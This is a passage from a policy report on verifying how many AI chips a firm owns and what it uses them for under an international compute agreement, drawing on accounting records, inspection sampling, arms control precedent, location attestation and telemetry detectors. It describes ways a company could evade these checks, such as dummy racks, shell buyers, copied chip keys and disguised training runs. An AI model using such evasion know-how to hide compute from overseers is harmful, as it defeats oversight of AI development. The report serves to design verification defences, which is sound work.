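The company needs this list to calculate its profit and taxes. US federal tax law lets it deduct the cost of equipment from its income, so federal tax inspectors look for equipment that doesn't exist or is listed at too high a cost. Many counties tax business equipment every year, so county assessors look for equipment missing from the list, although data centers often get exemptions. The company therefore has some reason not to overstate its equipment or leave any out.

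Auditors test the register by picking entries and looking for the machines, then by picking machines and looking for their entries. They usually worry more about assets that don't exist, because invented assets make a company look richer. The telephone company WorldCom, for example, booked $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as assets in 2001 and early 2002 to raise its profits. A verifier would worry more that real chips are missing from the register, so it would need to check from machines to entries far more than auditors do.

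Auditors also ignore errors too small to matter to investors. A common rule of thumb puts the limit at 5 percent of profit. Alphabet's operating profit in the first half of 2026 was $80 billion. Five percent of that is $4 billion, the price of more than 300,000 TPUv7 chips. Auditors use lower limits for individual accounts, but a clean audit opinion doesn't mean anyone has checked the number of chips.

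An in-house chip enters the register at cost, which for a TPU means what Google pays Broadcom plus shipping, assembly and installation. This excludes the cost of designing the chip, because US accounting rules count research and development as an expense in the year it happens. Nvidia's customers, however, pay for Nvidia's research and its profit in the price of every GPU. At the prices Epoch AI uses, a TPUv7 costs about $5,000 per H100-equivalent and a Blackwell about $15,000. A dollar of TPUs on Google's books therefore represents roughly three times as much computing power as a dollar of Blackwells, so a verifier who compared companies by the value of their servers would badly underestimate Google's computing power.

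A verifier with access to the register could compare additions with the packager's shipments. Firm A's packager shipped 1,030,000 chips, so Firm A should have added that many to its register, apart from any still on the way. If chips disappeared after leaving the packager, the register would show fewer. Firm A paid for all of them, so an accountant must have charged the missing ones to some other account, which gives the verifier a further clue.

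The verifier could then compare the disposals in Firm A's books with the chips it declared as scrapped. Each of the 20,000 chips should have a line in the books that ends on a certain date, a destruction certificate and perhaps a payment from a recycler. Outsiders can't do this check from published accounts. Alphabet charged $13.6 billion of depreciation in the first half of 2026, but its accumulated depreciation rose by only $7.4 billion. The other $6.2 billion left the books with assets that Alphabet retired, sold or reclassified. Some of it must belong to GFiber, an internet provider that Alphabet is spinning off, and the filing doesn't show how much belongs to servers.

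Inspectors can also check depreciation against the age of the fleet. If Firm A's million chips cost $6 billion and it writes them off evenly over six years, it should record about $83 million in depreciation a month. A charge of $100 million would suggest that the firm has 200,000 more chips than it declared, that its chips cost more, or that it writes them off faster, and inspectors could use the register to tell which.

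These tests work only if the register is detailed enough, and companies don't design registers to count chips. Many companies pool their assets, so one line might cover a rack or a whole month's deliveries to a building. The line may include processors, cables and cooling equipment along with the accelerators. If someone removed eight chips from a rack, the line covering it wouldn't change.

Leased machines appear in another company's register, or in a different part of the user's accounts. A company can leave a lease of a year or less off its balance sheet. In June 2026 Alphabet signed a short-term lease worth about $5.8 billion without saying in its filing what it was renting. S&P Global reports that Google is renting computing capacity from other cloud companies because it doesn't have enough of its own. If Google did this in a country outside the agreement, neither the chips nor their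 owner would appear in its register.

A chip that outlives its assumed life has a book value of zero but can still train a model. Amazon keeps the original cost of such equipment in its published totals, while another company might remove it from the books. A verifier should therefore use the number of items and their original cost, not book value. Prototypes may never enter the register, because US accounting rules require companies to expense equipment that they buy for one research project and can't use for anything else.

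An agreement could fix much of this by requiring each line to list the serial numbers of its packages, and requiring the company to keep the line until it has a destruction certificate. Declarations should also fall on the last day of a financial quarter, when accountants already close the books. A company could still cheat by leaving chips out of both lists, and it would lose only a few tax deductions. The federal deduction on $60 million of chips is worth about $13 million, and the company could keep even that by booking the chips as research supplies.

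### Estimating Google's chips from Broadcom's revenue

Without access to the register, an outsider has to estimate the number of chips from financial figures and chip prices. Google's accounts don't help with this, so Epoch AI starts with those of Google's supplier, Broadcom. In its 2025 financial year, Broadcom had about $20 billion in revenue from AI chips, including networking chips. Its executives said about 65 percent of this, or $13 billion, came from custom accelerators. Google accounted for perhaps 90 percent of that $13 billion, or about $12 billion.

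Broadcom doesn't publish Google's share. For 2024, Epoch AI could subtract the spending of the other main customer, Meta, which disclosed that it had spent about $987 million with Broadcom. Meta had to report this because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. For 2025, Epoch AI relied on analysts, whose estimates of Google's spending ranged from $11 billion to $13 billion. It also calculated that if Google's payments to Broadcom grew as fast as Google's capital spending, by about 75 percent, they would total $12 billion to $13 billion. These figures agree quite well, but the analysts may have used similar reasoning.

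The next step is the price. Epoch AI adds up what each TPU model costs to make: the processor die, the memory, the packaging, and the circuit board and testing. It then adds Broadcom's profit. If Broadcom keeps a share m of the price as gross profit, then:

price = manufacturing cost / (1 − m)

A chip that costs $4,800 to make would sell for $12,000 at a 60 percent margin, the margin Epoch AI mainly assumes. Analysts' estimates and Broadcom's hints are consistent with margins from 50 to 65 percent, so the price could be from $9,600 to $13,700.

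Broadcom made three TPU models for Google that year. The table shows how many of each Google could have bought if it had spent the whole $12 billion on one model. The last column uses Google's published 8-bit speeds.

| Model | Median price to Google | Chips for $12 billion | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| TPU v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
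| TPUv7 | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

The mix of models affects the chip count more than anything else in the calculation. Differences between analysts' figures for Google's total spending change the count by less than 10 percent either way. Uncertainty about the price of a v6e, $3,400 to $5,000, changes it by a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that Google bought only v6e gives almost three times as many chips as assuming that it bought only TPUv7. Each billion dollars of spending moved from TPUv7 to v6e adds about 160,000 chips.

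Epoch AI has little evidence about the mix of TPU models in production. It uses Google's launch dates, industry reports and conversations with experts, who say that Broadcom tends to switch quickly from one model to its successor. It assumes that the TPUv7 was only a minority of production by the third quarter of 2025, but warns that the actual mix could be very different.

Total computing power is a little easier to estimate than the number of chips. The same spending buys similar computing power in v6e or TPUv7 chips, because the TPUv7 is both more expensive and faster. The v5p is the exception, since Google paid more per unit of speed for it, perhaps for its larger memory. If an agreement counts H100-equivalents, some errors in the assumed mix of chip models would therefore matter much less than if it counts packages.

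The method will get harder to use as Broadcom makes more TPUs for other buyers and Google buys some through MediaTek. An inspector with access to Broadcom's invoices wouldn't need the method, because invoices list the model and quantity.

### How well such estimates have done

Two chip makers have published totals that outsiders can check their estimates against. Nvidia's figures are the fairer test of a method based on revenue. Epoch AI's estimate was too low for Blackwell and too high for Hopper, but its total for the two generations was 6.84 million GPUs against Nvidia's 7 million, an error of about 2 percent. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned some revenue to the wrong generation, which would again be an error in the mix of chips. A similar estimate for an in-house chip should be less accurate, because Nvidia's revenue and prices are much better known.

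The other test is Amazon's Trainium2. Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million chips, 1.8 times the 1.4 million that Amazon then disclosed. This doesn't show how accurate revenue-based estimates are, because Epoch AI based its estimate on data centers. It estimates that two Project Rainier sites, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about a million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025. To get a total, it had to guess what share of all Trainium2 chips was at those sites.

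Epoch AI has since published a version of this calculation. It assumes that the two sites held 70 to 85 percent of the chips that Anthropic used, and that Anthropic used 60 to 90 percent of all Trainium2 chips. The result is 1.9 million chips, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range. If Amazon's figure is right and the two sites held a million chips, they held over 70 percent of the total, while the middle of Epoch AI's assumptions implies 58 percent. The count at the sites could also be wrong, since in October Amazon had confirmed only about half a million chips in Indiana.

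A forecast based on the supply chain was more accurate. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley used TSMC's packaging capacity to predict that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. Adding the roughly 300,000 that Epoch AI now assigns to 2024 gives 1.4 million, which matches Amazon's total. The exact match means little because Epoch AI derived the 300,000 partly from that total, but the forecast was certainly closer than 2.5 million. Analysts' figures for older Amazon chips are even further apart, implying that anywhere from 200,000 to a million Trainium1 and Inferentia chips were made or deployed in 2024.

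Amazon's accounts could not have shown whether the first estimate or the disclosed figure was right. The two differ by 1.1 million chips, which would have cost $4.4 billion at $4,000 each. Amazon's servers and network equipment grew by $59 billion in 2025, so a difference of a few billion dollars in Trainium spending would not have stood out.

### What Firm A's accounts can reveal

Suppose Firm A's published accounts list its AI accelerators separately, which is more than Google or Amazon discloses. The accounts put their total cost at $6 billion, and analysts estimate that each chip costs between $5,000 and $7,500. That implies between 0.8 and 1.2 million chips. The declared figure of one million fits, but so would 900,000 or 1.1 million. To detect a 1 percent gap, an outsider would have to know the average price to within $60.

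Checking the published total would expose only a very large lie. At $7,500 a chip, a million chips would cost $7.5 billion, so spending up to that level would look consistent with the declaration. If the chips really cost $6,000 each, Firm A could own 1.25 million for the same amount. The extra 250,000 chips would be more than it has at any of its five sites, and they could reach even the loosest proposed training limit, 10^27 FLOP, in less than four months. Many Chinese companies publish less about their equipment, so their accounts would probably leave room for more undeclared chips.

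Published accounts are therefore most useful for catching a company that declares a small fleet while spending enough for a huge one, and for listing leases, joint ventures and half-built sites for inspectors to ask about. Firm A's internal records could reveal much smaller gaps, because invoices show both the price paid and the number of chips. An inspector could add up the quantities, compare them with the register line by line and ask about any chip that Firm A had paid for but not listed.

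Firm A could get around this check by having somebody else pay for the chips. If a company it secretly controlled bought 10,000 chips, Firm A's register, invoices and bank statements would all be accurate and consistent with one another. The verifier would have to find the purchase in the packager's records, or find the chips themselves.

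## Inspecting the data centers

If Firm A moved 10,000 accelerators out of its data centers after paying for them, its invoices and its packager's records would still match its declaration. Only someone who visited the sites could notice that the chips were missing. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready for use today, but it takes many people, and inspectors can't see what happens between visits.

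### From site diagrams to short-notice visits

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose that a company send inspectors its serial numbers, a map of its racks, and its shipping and receiving logs before each visit. The paper covers US export controls, but they expect the same methods to help with international agreements. For an in-house fleet, the map should also mark storerooms, repair shops, cable routes and every door wide enough for a rack. Inspectors could then ask about a hall that has cooling and heavy power lines but no racks on the map.

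Avellar and Grunewald also want the names of the staff who will show inspectors around. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone to China, and inspectors saw non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm.

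The first visit is a full inventory. If two inspectors need three minutes to scan and photograph a rack, four pairs can cover the 3,125 racks at one of Firm A's sites in about 40 hours. They have to count all five sites in the same week, and Firm A has to stop moving racks until they finish. Otherwise a few trucks could carry the same racks from one site to the next. The job takes 40 inspectors, a large number by the standards of arms control. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, fields about 100, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*

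During the inventory, inspectors attach tags and seals. A tag gives a rack an identity that is hard to copy, and a seal shows whether anyone has opened the rack. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear facilities have more than 23,000 seals. A rack is harder to keep sealed than a container of plutonium, because technicians have to open it for repairs. In a study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45 percent of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs needed replacement each year. At that rate, Firm A would swap 4,500 chips a year, or two or three a day at each site. A technician could make each swap on camera and attach a new seal afterwards, although failed cables and power supplies would add more repairs.

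Between visits, cameras monitor the exits. The IAEA puts its cameras in housings that reveal tampering. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera in view of another and giving it a secret key that proves where the footage came from, because a company could otherwise substitute AI-generated video. They also describe a nuclear safeguards system that combines cameras with laser scanners, so a cheater would have to fool both. Such a system should catch anyone wheeling out a one-ton rack, but it might miss a single accelerator, which fits in a backpack.

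Routine visits are meant to catch what the cameras miss. Inspectors open a random sample of racks and check the chips inside. Scher and colleagues would have parties accept continuous on-site verification, which they compare to American slaughterhouses, which can't operate unless a government inspector is there. Resident inspectors would be practical for a company with five very large sites, but much less practical for one with hundreds of small sites.

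Some disputes require an inspection before the next routine visit. For example, a government might suspect that Firm A has put chips in a warehouse or is still using a data center it declared closed. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 to 2026, allowed short-notice visits to formerly declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further and lets any member request a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site, but in the meantime they can watch the exits, keep traffic logs and search departing vehicles. That delay would give a data center's operator plenty of time to erase files, but it would be hard to remove racks without the inspectors noticing.

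No government has requested a challenge inspection under the convention. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that governments don't invoke this right when a powerful country protects the suspect. They propose that unusual data trigger a visit automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. At Firm A, the trigger could be a camera failure or a seal broken with no recorded repair.

### How many racks to check

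Opening all 15,625 racks on every visit would be slow and would disrupt Firm A's work. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem with containers of uranium and use a formula to decide how many to open:

n = N × (1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of declared items, d is the number of false ones inspectors want to be able to detect, b is the chance they accept of missing all d, and n is the number they have to check. If inspectors pick n of N racks at random, the chance that they miss one particular false rack is 1 − n/N. The chance that they miss all d is roughly that number raised to the power d. Setting this equal to b and solving for n gives the formula. The true chance of missing them all is slightly lower than b, because inspectors never check the same rack twice.

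Suppose 1 percent of Firm A's racks, or 156, hold dummies instead of the 64 working chips declared for each, so about 10,000 chips are missing. If inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of missing every false rack, b is 0.05. The 156th root of 0.05 is about 0.981, so they have to check 1.9 percent of the 15,625 racks, or about 300.

The table gives the sample size for other amounts of cheating. The last column assumes that the missing chips work elsewhere at 40 percent of their peak speed.

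| Falsely declared racks | Missing chips | Racks to check for a 95% chance | Time for the missing chips to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,563 (10%) | 100,000 | 30 | 7 hours |
| 156 (1%) | 10,000 | 298 | 3 days |
| 16 (0.1%) | 1,000 | 2,668 | 4 weeks |
| 1 | 64 | 14,844 | 15 months |

Inspectors can easily catch large-scale cheating, but the sample they need grows quickly as the amount of cheating shrinks. Repeated visits help if the false racks stay in place. If there are 16 false racks, inspectors checking a sample of 298 have only about a 25 percent chance of finding at least one, but four such visits a year raise the chance to about 70 percent.

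Firm A could also take one chip from each of 10,000 racks, so that every rack looked nearly full. To guard against this, inspectors can pick a rack at random and then pick one of its 64 positions at random. Each position they pick then has a 1 percent chance of being false, whether the missing chips came from a few racks or from thousands. A sample of 300 positions is therefore enough in both cases, as long as Firm A learns which position was picked only when the inspectors are standing in front of the rack. The inspectors should also spread the sample over all five sites, because Firm A could put every dummy at the one site it didn't expect them to visit.

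These checks test only what Firm A declared. If the firm has another 10,000 chips in an undeclared building, inspectors can open every declared rack and find nothing wrong. Iraq hid a nuclear weapons program in the 1980s even though IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. Avellar and Grunewald attribute this partly to the agency's reliance on such visits. The IAEA has since combined visits with other information about a country.

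The formula doesn't determine how much cheating is tolerable. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that neither number came from a technical expert. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections. Governments would have to make the same kind of judgment about b and d.

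### Authenticating a chip that nobody sells

After opening a rack, inspectors need to confirm that it holds the declared accelerators and not older chips or empty packages. They can check an Nvidia GPU against its datasheet and against an identical one they have bought. They can also use Nvidia's online service to confirm the chip's identity and firmware, although *5G CATS* (2026) notes that the service doesn't cover location. Firm A's accelerator has no public datasheet and isn't sold. Only Firm A can vouch for it, and Firm A regards the design as a trade secret.

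Google's TPUs fall in between. An inspector can rent one through Google's cloud, but Google still controls it. Now that Google also sells TPUs, a customer such as Anthropic or Meta could supply an independent reference part. This wouldn't help with a new TPU model that Google kept for itself.

Inspectors could take reference samples of in-house chips at the factory. They would pick, say, 50 finished packages at random from the packaging line, seal them in boxes and store them in a vault that needs two keys, one held by the company. If the inspectors later doubted a chip in a data center, they and the company could open a box together and compare the chip with a sample by weight, size, x-ray images and electrical behavior. The company's design would never leave its premises. But the inspectors have to choose the samples themselves, since the company could otherwise hand over weaker chips,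 and they need new samples after every design change.

Comparing a sample of chips can show that they match, but not that they do only what the company says. To check that, a verifier could scan a chip's circuits and compare them with the design files. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an unsolved research problem. Comparing scans of two chips should be easier, because nobody has to interpret the design, but the scanning usually destroys both chips. Ansari cites a scheme for auditing AI companies that includes destructive testing only at its highest level of assurance, a level its designers don't yet consider feasible.

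Performance tests are cheaper. Inspectors can time how long a chip takes to run a program they bring themselves. The program could multiply two square matrices, A and B, with 100,000 rows each. This takes about 2 × 10^15 operations, or two seconds at the peak speed of Firm A's chip. In 16-bit arithmetic, the two matrices and their product, C, take up 60 gigabytes, which fits in an H100's memory. The inspectors can check the result on their own computer without repeating the multiplication. They pick a random list of 100,000 numbers, x, and compare A(Bx) with Cx. The two should match apart from rounding errors, and the check takes about 1/30,000 as many operations as the multiplication.

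A correct answer within four seconds shows that the chip reaches at least half its declared speed, which a dummy chip could not do. Inspectors should first unplug the rack from the network so that a machine elsewhere can't supply the answers. They should also test all 64 chips at once so that one working chip can't answer for the others. Firm A would have to translate the program for its own hardware, but doing so would not let it fake a correct answer. Neither this test nor a lab test of a chip's rating can detect a chip that Firm A has deliberately slowed down.

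Inspectors can also look up a chip's serial number in the foundry and packaging records. Labels are easy to copy, as in the Super Micro case, so inspectors do better to read the identity stored in the silicon as well. But they read that identity through Firm A's software, and a dummy with a cheap processor could report any number the firm chose. The records are therefore good for finding duplicates and unknown chips, but are weak evidence that the part in the rack is genuine.

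These checks work only if the host lets inspectors reach the racks. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with access to sensitive sites through managed access, rules that let the host protect secrets while inspectors confirm a specific fact. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned or controlled chemicals are present. If a building is sensitive, the host can let inspectors choose a certain number of rooms at random instead of showing them all. In exceptional cases, it can admit only one inspector. A host that withholds access must make every reasonable effort to settle the question another way.

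These rules would suit a data center quite well. Firm A could cover its cooling system and network switches, turn off its monitoring screens, and leave only the packages and their serial numbers in view. A test could report "pass" or "fail" without giving the exact speed. Similarly, when New START inspectors counted the warheads on a missile, the host could cover the warheads, but the inspectors had to be able to see how many there were.

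Inspections would still leak some information. The number of racks in a hall reveals a company's computing capacity, and the thickness of the cable bundles suggests how it connects its chips. Data centers may also run military or intelligence work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) advises governments to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A company that mixes classified computing with its in-house fleet would make every inspection harder to negotiate.

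For routine visits, serial numbers and a short performance test are probably enough, because they reveal missing chips and crude replicas with little effort. Inspectors can reserve the sealed samples for disputes. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a forum post on verification design, also advises against relying on seals, physical fingerprints or built-in keys as the only defense against counterfeits. The inspectors' own instruments should be simple, because countries can agree on scales and stopwatches more easily than on a chip. According to another forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, since each feared that the other's spies would tamper with it.

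### Remote location checks

Inspectors could visit less often if the chips themselves could prove where they were. In the usual proposal, a trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the time t between question and answer sets a maximum distance:

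maximum distance = ½ × t × 200 kilometers per millisecond

If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometers. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the chip's operator can add delay, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the method can usually identify only the country, unless the landmark is very close. Inspectors would therefore want a landmark at each of Firm A's sites.

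The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes timing checks combined with physical inspections as the most feasible way to locate chips. But the method only works on chips that are switched on and connected, so it can't find chips in a warehouse or on a truck.

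Locating chips by network delay also has weaknesses that a large company could easily exploit. Ordinary internet traffic takes detours, and a system that allows for them when it converts delay into distance will underestimate the distance to a chip whose owner has a direct fiber line, as Google and Amazon often do. A more basic problem is that anyone who copies the chip's secret key can make another machine respond in its place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could protect their keys against a determined government.

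Nvidia installs the keys in its GPUs, so Google would have to extract one to cheat with those chips. With TPUs, Google can design the key system, write the firmware and operate the network, so it could simply keep copies of the keys from the beginning. The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) notes that Google already uses built-in security hardware to check remotely that chips in its data centers have not been compromised. These checks protect Google against hackers, but a verifier who relied on them would have to trust the company under inspection.

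CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmarks, to avoid conflicts of interest. Independent landmarks would make the timing trustworthy, but the answers would still depend on keys that the maker controls. Baker and colleagues observe that a chip's vendor normally decides which system software the chip will run, and suggest that the vendor could let the verifier decide instead. Inspectors would then also want to watch the company install the keys at the packaging plant. A designer could still build in a hidden way to read the keys, so the verifier would again have to compare circuits with design files.

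*China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia over alleged location tracking in its H20 chips. A government that objects to a foreign maker tracking chips in its territory is unlikely to accept a verification system run by that maker.

Physical fingerprints could replace the keys, because no two chips are exactly alike. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) identifies a chip by having its parts try to update a shared counter at the same time. The order in which they finish differs slightly from chip to chip. In tests on 24 Nvidia H200s, one run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and the better of two runs did so every time. Inspectors would have to record each chip's fingerprints before the company received it, so for an in-house fleet this too would have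 to happen at the packaging plant.

The method is far from ready for a million chips. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature, or that software cannot imitate them. Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds. An owner who could finish it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough to put the chip 2,900 kilometers farther away without the response seeming late.

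Avellar and Grunewald propose an old-fashioned check that doesn't depend on keys or timing. A regulator picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby office. The owner can't do this if the chips are in another country or in use at a secret site it doesn't want to disturb. Requests for 300 chips a year would barely affect Firm A, which already replaces about 4,500. The office would need a reference sample to confirm that Firm A had sent a real accelerator with its original label.

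### What arms control inspections achieved

New START is the closest precedent for counting equipment that the other side is allowed to keep. Each party gave every missile and bomber covered by the treaty an identifier and notified the other whenever it moved one between declared sites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2021), each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, up to ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At those bases, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The treaty dropped the earlier practice of stationing inspectors permanently at missile factories, where one American inspector recalled that months could pass without a missile to inspect.

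The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections and exchanged 19,852 notifications under New START in about a decade, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. But the samples were small. If 1 percent of Russia's missiles had carried extra warheads, ten random checks a year would have had only about a 10 percent chance of finding one. If 20 percent had, the chance would have been almost 90 percent. The inspections could therefore deter large violations but not rule out small ones. Both governments also relied on satellites.

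Russia stopped allowing New START inspections in 2022 and stopped sending data in 2023. According to the US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), American officials were still highly confident that Russia hadn't greatly exceeded the treaty's limits in 2024. But they thought it might have slightly exceeded the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, and they could no longer certify that it was complying. They also acknowledged that inspections would not have removed all uncertainty. A small excess of warheads made little difference to the nuclear balance, but under a limit of 10^24 FLOP, a gap of 1 percent in Firm A's fleet would be enough for a violation.

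Inspections under New START cost little compared with the weapons. The Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Demand Details of New START Implementation* puts the budget for American inspection, monitoring and escort teams at just over $8 million in fiscal 2012. In a full year those teams could make 18 inspections and escort the Russians on 18 more, at about $220,000 each. At that price, quarterly visits to Firm A's five sites would cost $4.4 million a year, less than 0.1% of the cost of its chips. The host has expenses too. The Pentagon tentatively estimated that all its work under the treaty would cost $880.5 million to $1,169 million over ten years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Quote of the Day* (2012).

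Inspectors of AI chips would probably cost more than IAEA or OPCW inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that those inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Engineers at that level might be needed to judge whether a company has rigged a performance test, though not to count racks. The number of sites is manageable, however. The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and the largest in-house fleets occupy far fewer.

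The comparison with weapons is weaker in other ways. A missile design can stay in service for decades, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures have changed little since 1997. Google changes its TPU designs far more often, so inspectors would constantly need new reference samples and tests. Chips are also much easier to move than missiles, and they emit no radiation that would reveal them. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, the nerve gas sarin has no civilian use. Finding it can therefore prove a violation, but finding 200,000 accelerators where Firm A said they would be doesn't show whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a banned model.

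## Telling frontier training from search, advertising and other uses

Even a perfect count of Firm A's chips can't show what they are used for. Training a model, answering a chatbot's users and choosing advertisements all consist largely of multiplying matrices, and one chip can do all three in a day. If Firm A used 5 percent of its fleet to train a secret model for 90 days, at 40 percent of peak speed, the chips would perform:

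50,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

That is 160 times the limit Scher and colleagues propose and 16 times the one Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The registry would stay accurate, and customers might not notice that one chip in twenty was being used for something else. The table shows how many chips Firm A would have to misuse for 90 days to reach each limit.

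| Training limit (FLOP) | Chips needed for 90 days | Share of Firm A's fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | about 320 | 0.03% |
| 10^25 | about 3,200 | 0.3% |
| 10^27 | about 320,000 | 32% |

### Fleets that change jobs during the day

People search, watch videos and use chatbots more at some hours than at others. Reserving chips for each service would leave many idle at quiet times, so companies use scheduling software to reassign them to jobs that can wait. Outsiders can't see these reassignments, which is the main reason Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's computing power is so uncertain.

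Large training runs used to be a poor use for borrowed chips, because the chips had to work in step and stay together for months. Google has since developed a version of its DiLoCo method that loosens both requirements. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which eight groups of chips at separate locations trained a model with 12 billion parameters about as fast as eight groups in one place. Ordinary training across the same distances was more than 10 to 20 times slower. In simulations, a new group could join a run without downtime if copying the model to it took no longer than about six training steps. The paper presents the method as a way to "scavenge compute across regions".

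The test model was far smaller than a leading model. But if the method works at full scale, chips could serve video during the day and join a training run overnight, and an inspector who visited at noon would see only the video work.

### What a verifier has to establish

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared work, that this work follows the rules, that known data centers run no undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden data centers or chips. A mixed fleet makes it especially hard to rule out undeclared work at known data centers, because a firm could describe 10,000 jobs truthfully and leave out one.

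Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks: security features in the chips, taps on the network, sensors for physical quantities such as power, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They want each layer to detect violations without the others, so that a cheater has to defeat all six. The chip layer is the weakest for an in-house fleet, since the company under inspection designs the chips. The three layers that rely on people need little new technology. Some staff at Firm A would know about a run on 50,000 chips, because somebody has to set it up, keep it going and explain to other teams why they can't have the machines. But Baker and colleagues warn that the value of such evidence depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are.

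In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the article on chip use lets the technical body choose its verification methods. The options include inspectors, cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and rerunning declared work. The body could also limit the links between chips. If it still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

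| Method | What it measures or restricts | What it can reveal | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator logs | Which job used which chips, and for how long | Product and research plans | Available now, but the company writes them |
| Power and heat sensors | Activity of a chip, rack or building | How busy the chips are, and possibly the design of a model | Tested on single chips, simulated for buildings |
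| Sampled network traffic | Data that crosses selected links | Little until the verifier asks for the data behind a sample | Design stage |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a job produces the declared result | Code, data and models, to a trusted machine | At least two years of development |
| Link limits | How fast groups of chips can exchange data | Part of the network layout | Possible with existing equipment |
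| Separate halls | Which buildings may train models | How much capacity goes to training | Possible now, at a cost in idle chips |

### Operator logs and built-in readings

Firm A's scheduler already records which job ran on which chips. This log is easy to collect and gives the verifier a claim to test, but it would interest competitors because it shows how much computing power each product and research project gets. Firm A can also edit the log, so it proves nothing on its own, and the verifier needs a second source that would reveal false entries.

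Reading the chips' own sensors is one possible way to tell training from other uses. Nvidia GPUs report their power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and a few other measurements without slowing down the work. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine such readings once a second on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data center chip. They collected 1,404 runs of training, inference (running a finished model) and other work such as rendering, totaling about 117 GPU-hours. A program that learned from these runs told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the permitted work as training. The readings contain no code, data or model weights, so the method reveals little secret information.

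Rahman and Tajdari then repeatedly disguised training in new ways and improved the detector in response. The detector caught every disguise it had been trained on. When the evader had full knowledge of an earlier detector, an improved version caught between 43 and 87 percent of disguises of a kind it hadn't been trained on. On servers with several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6 percent even of unfamiliar disguises, because chips exchange data during training in patterns that are hard to conceal. This is encouraging because companies train leading models on many chips, but the largest machines tested had only eight.

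A verifier could check randomly chosen hours of chip time from Firm A's log instead of checking every chip all the time. If 5 percent of the fleet were secretly training, 59 checks would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one hour of that training. On average, they would include three hours of real training and, at Rahman and Tajdari's error rate, produce about two false alarms, which inspectors could easily investigate. If Firm A misused only 320 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, the verifier would need about 9,300 checks for the same chance. Those would also include three hours of real training on average, but would produce about 280 false alarms. Under the tightest limit, most of the work would therefore be ruling out false alarms, which needs a more conclusive method.

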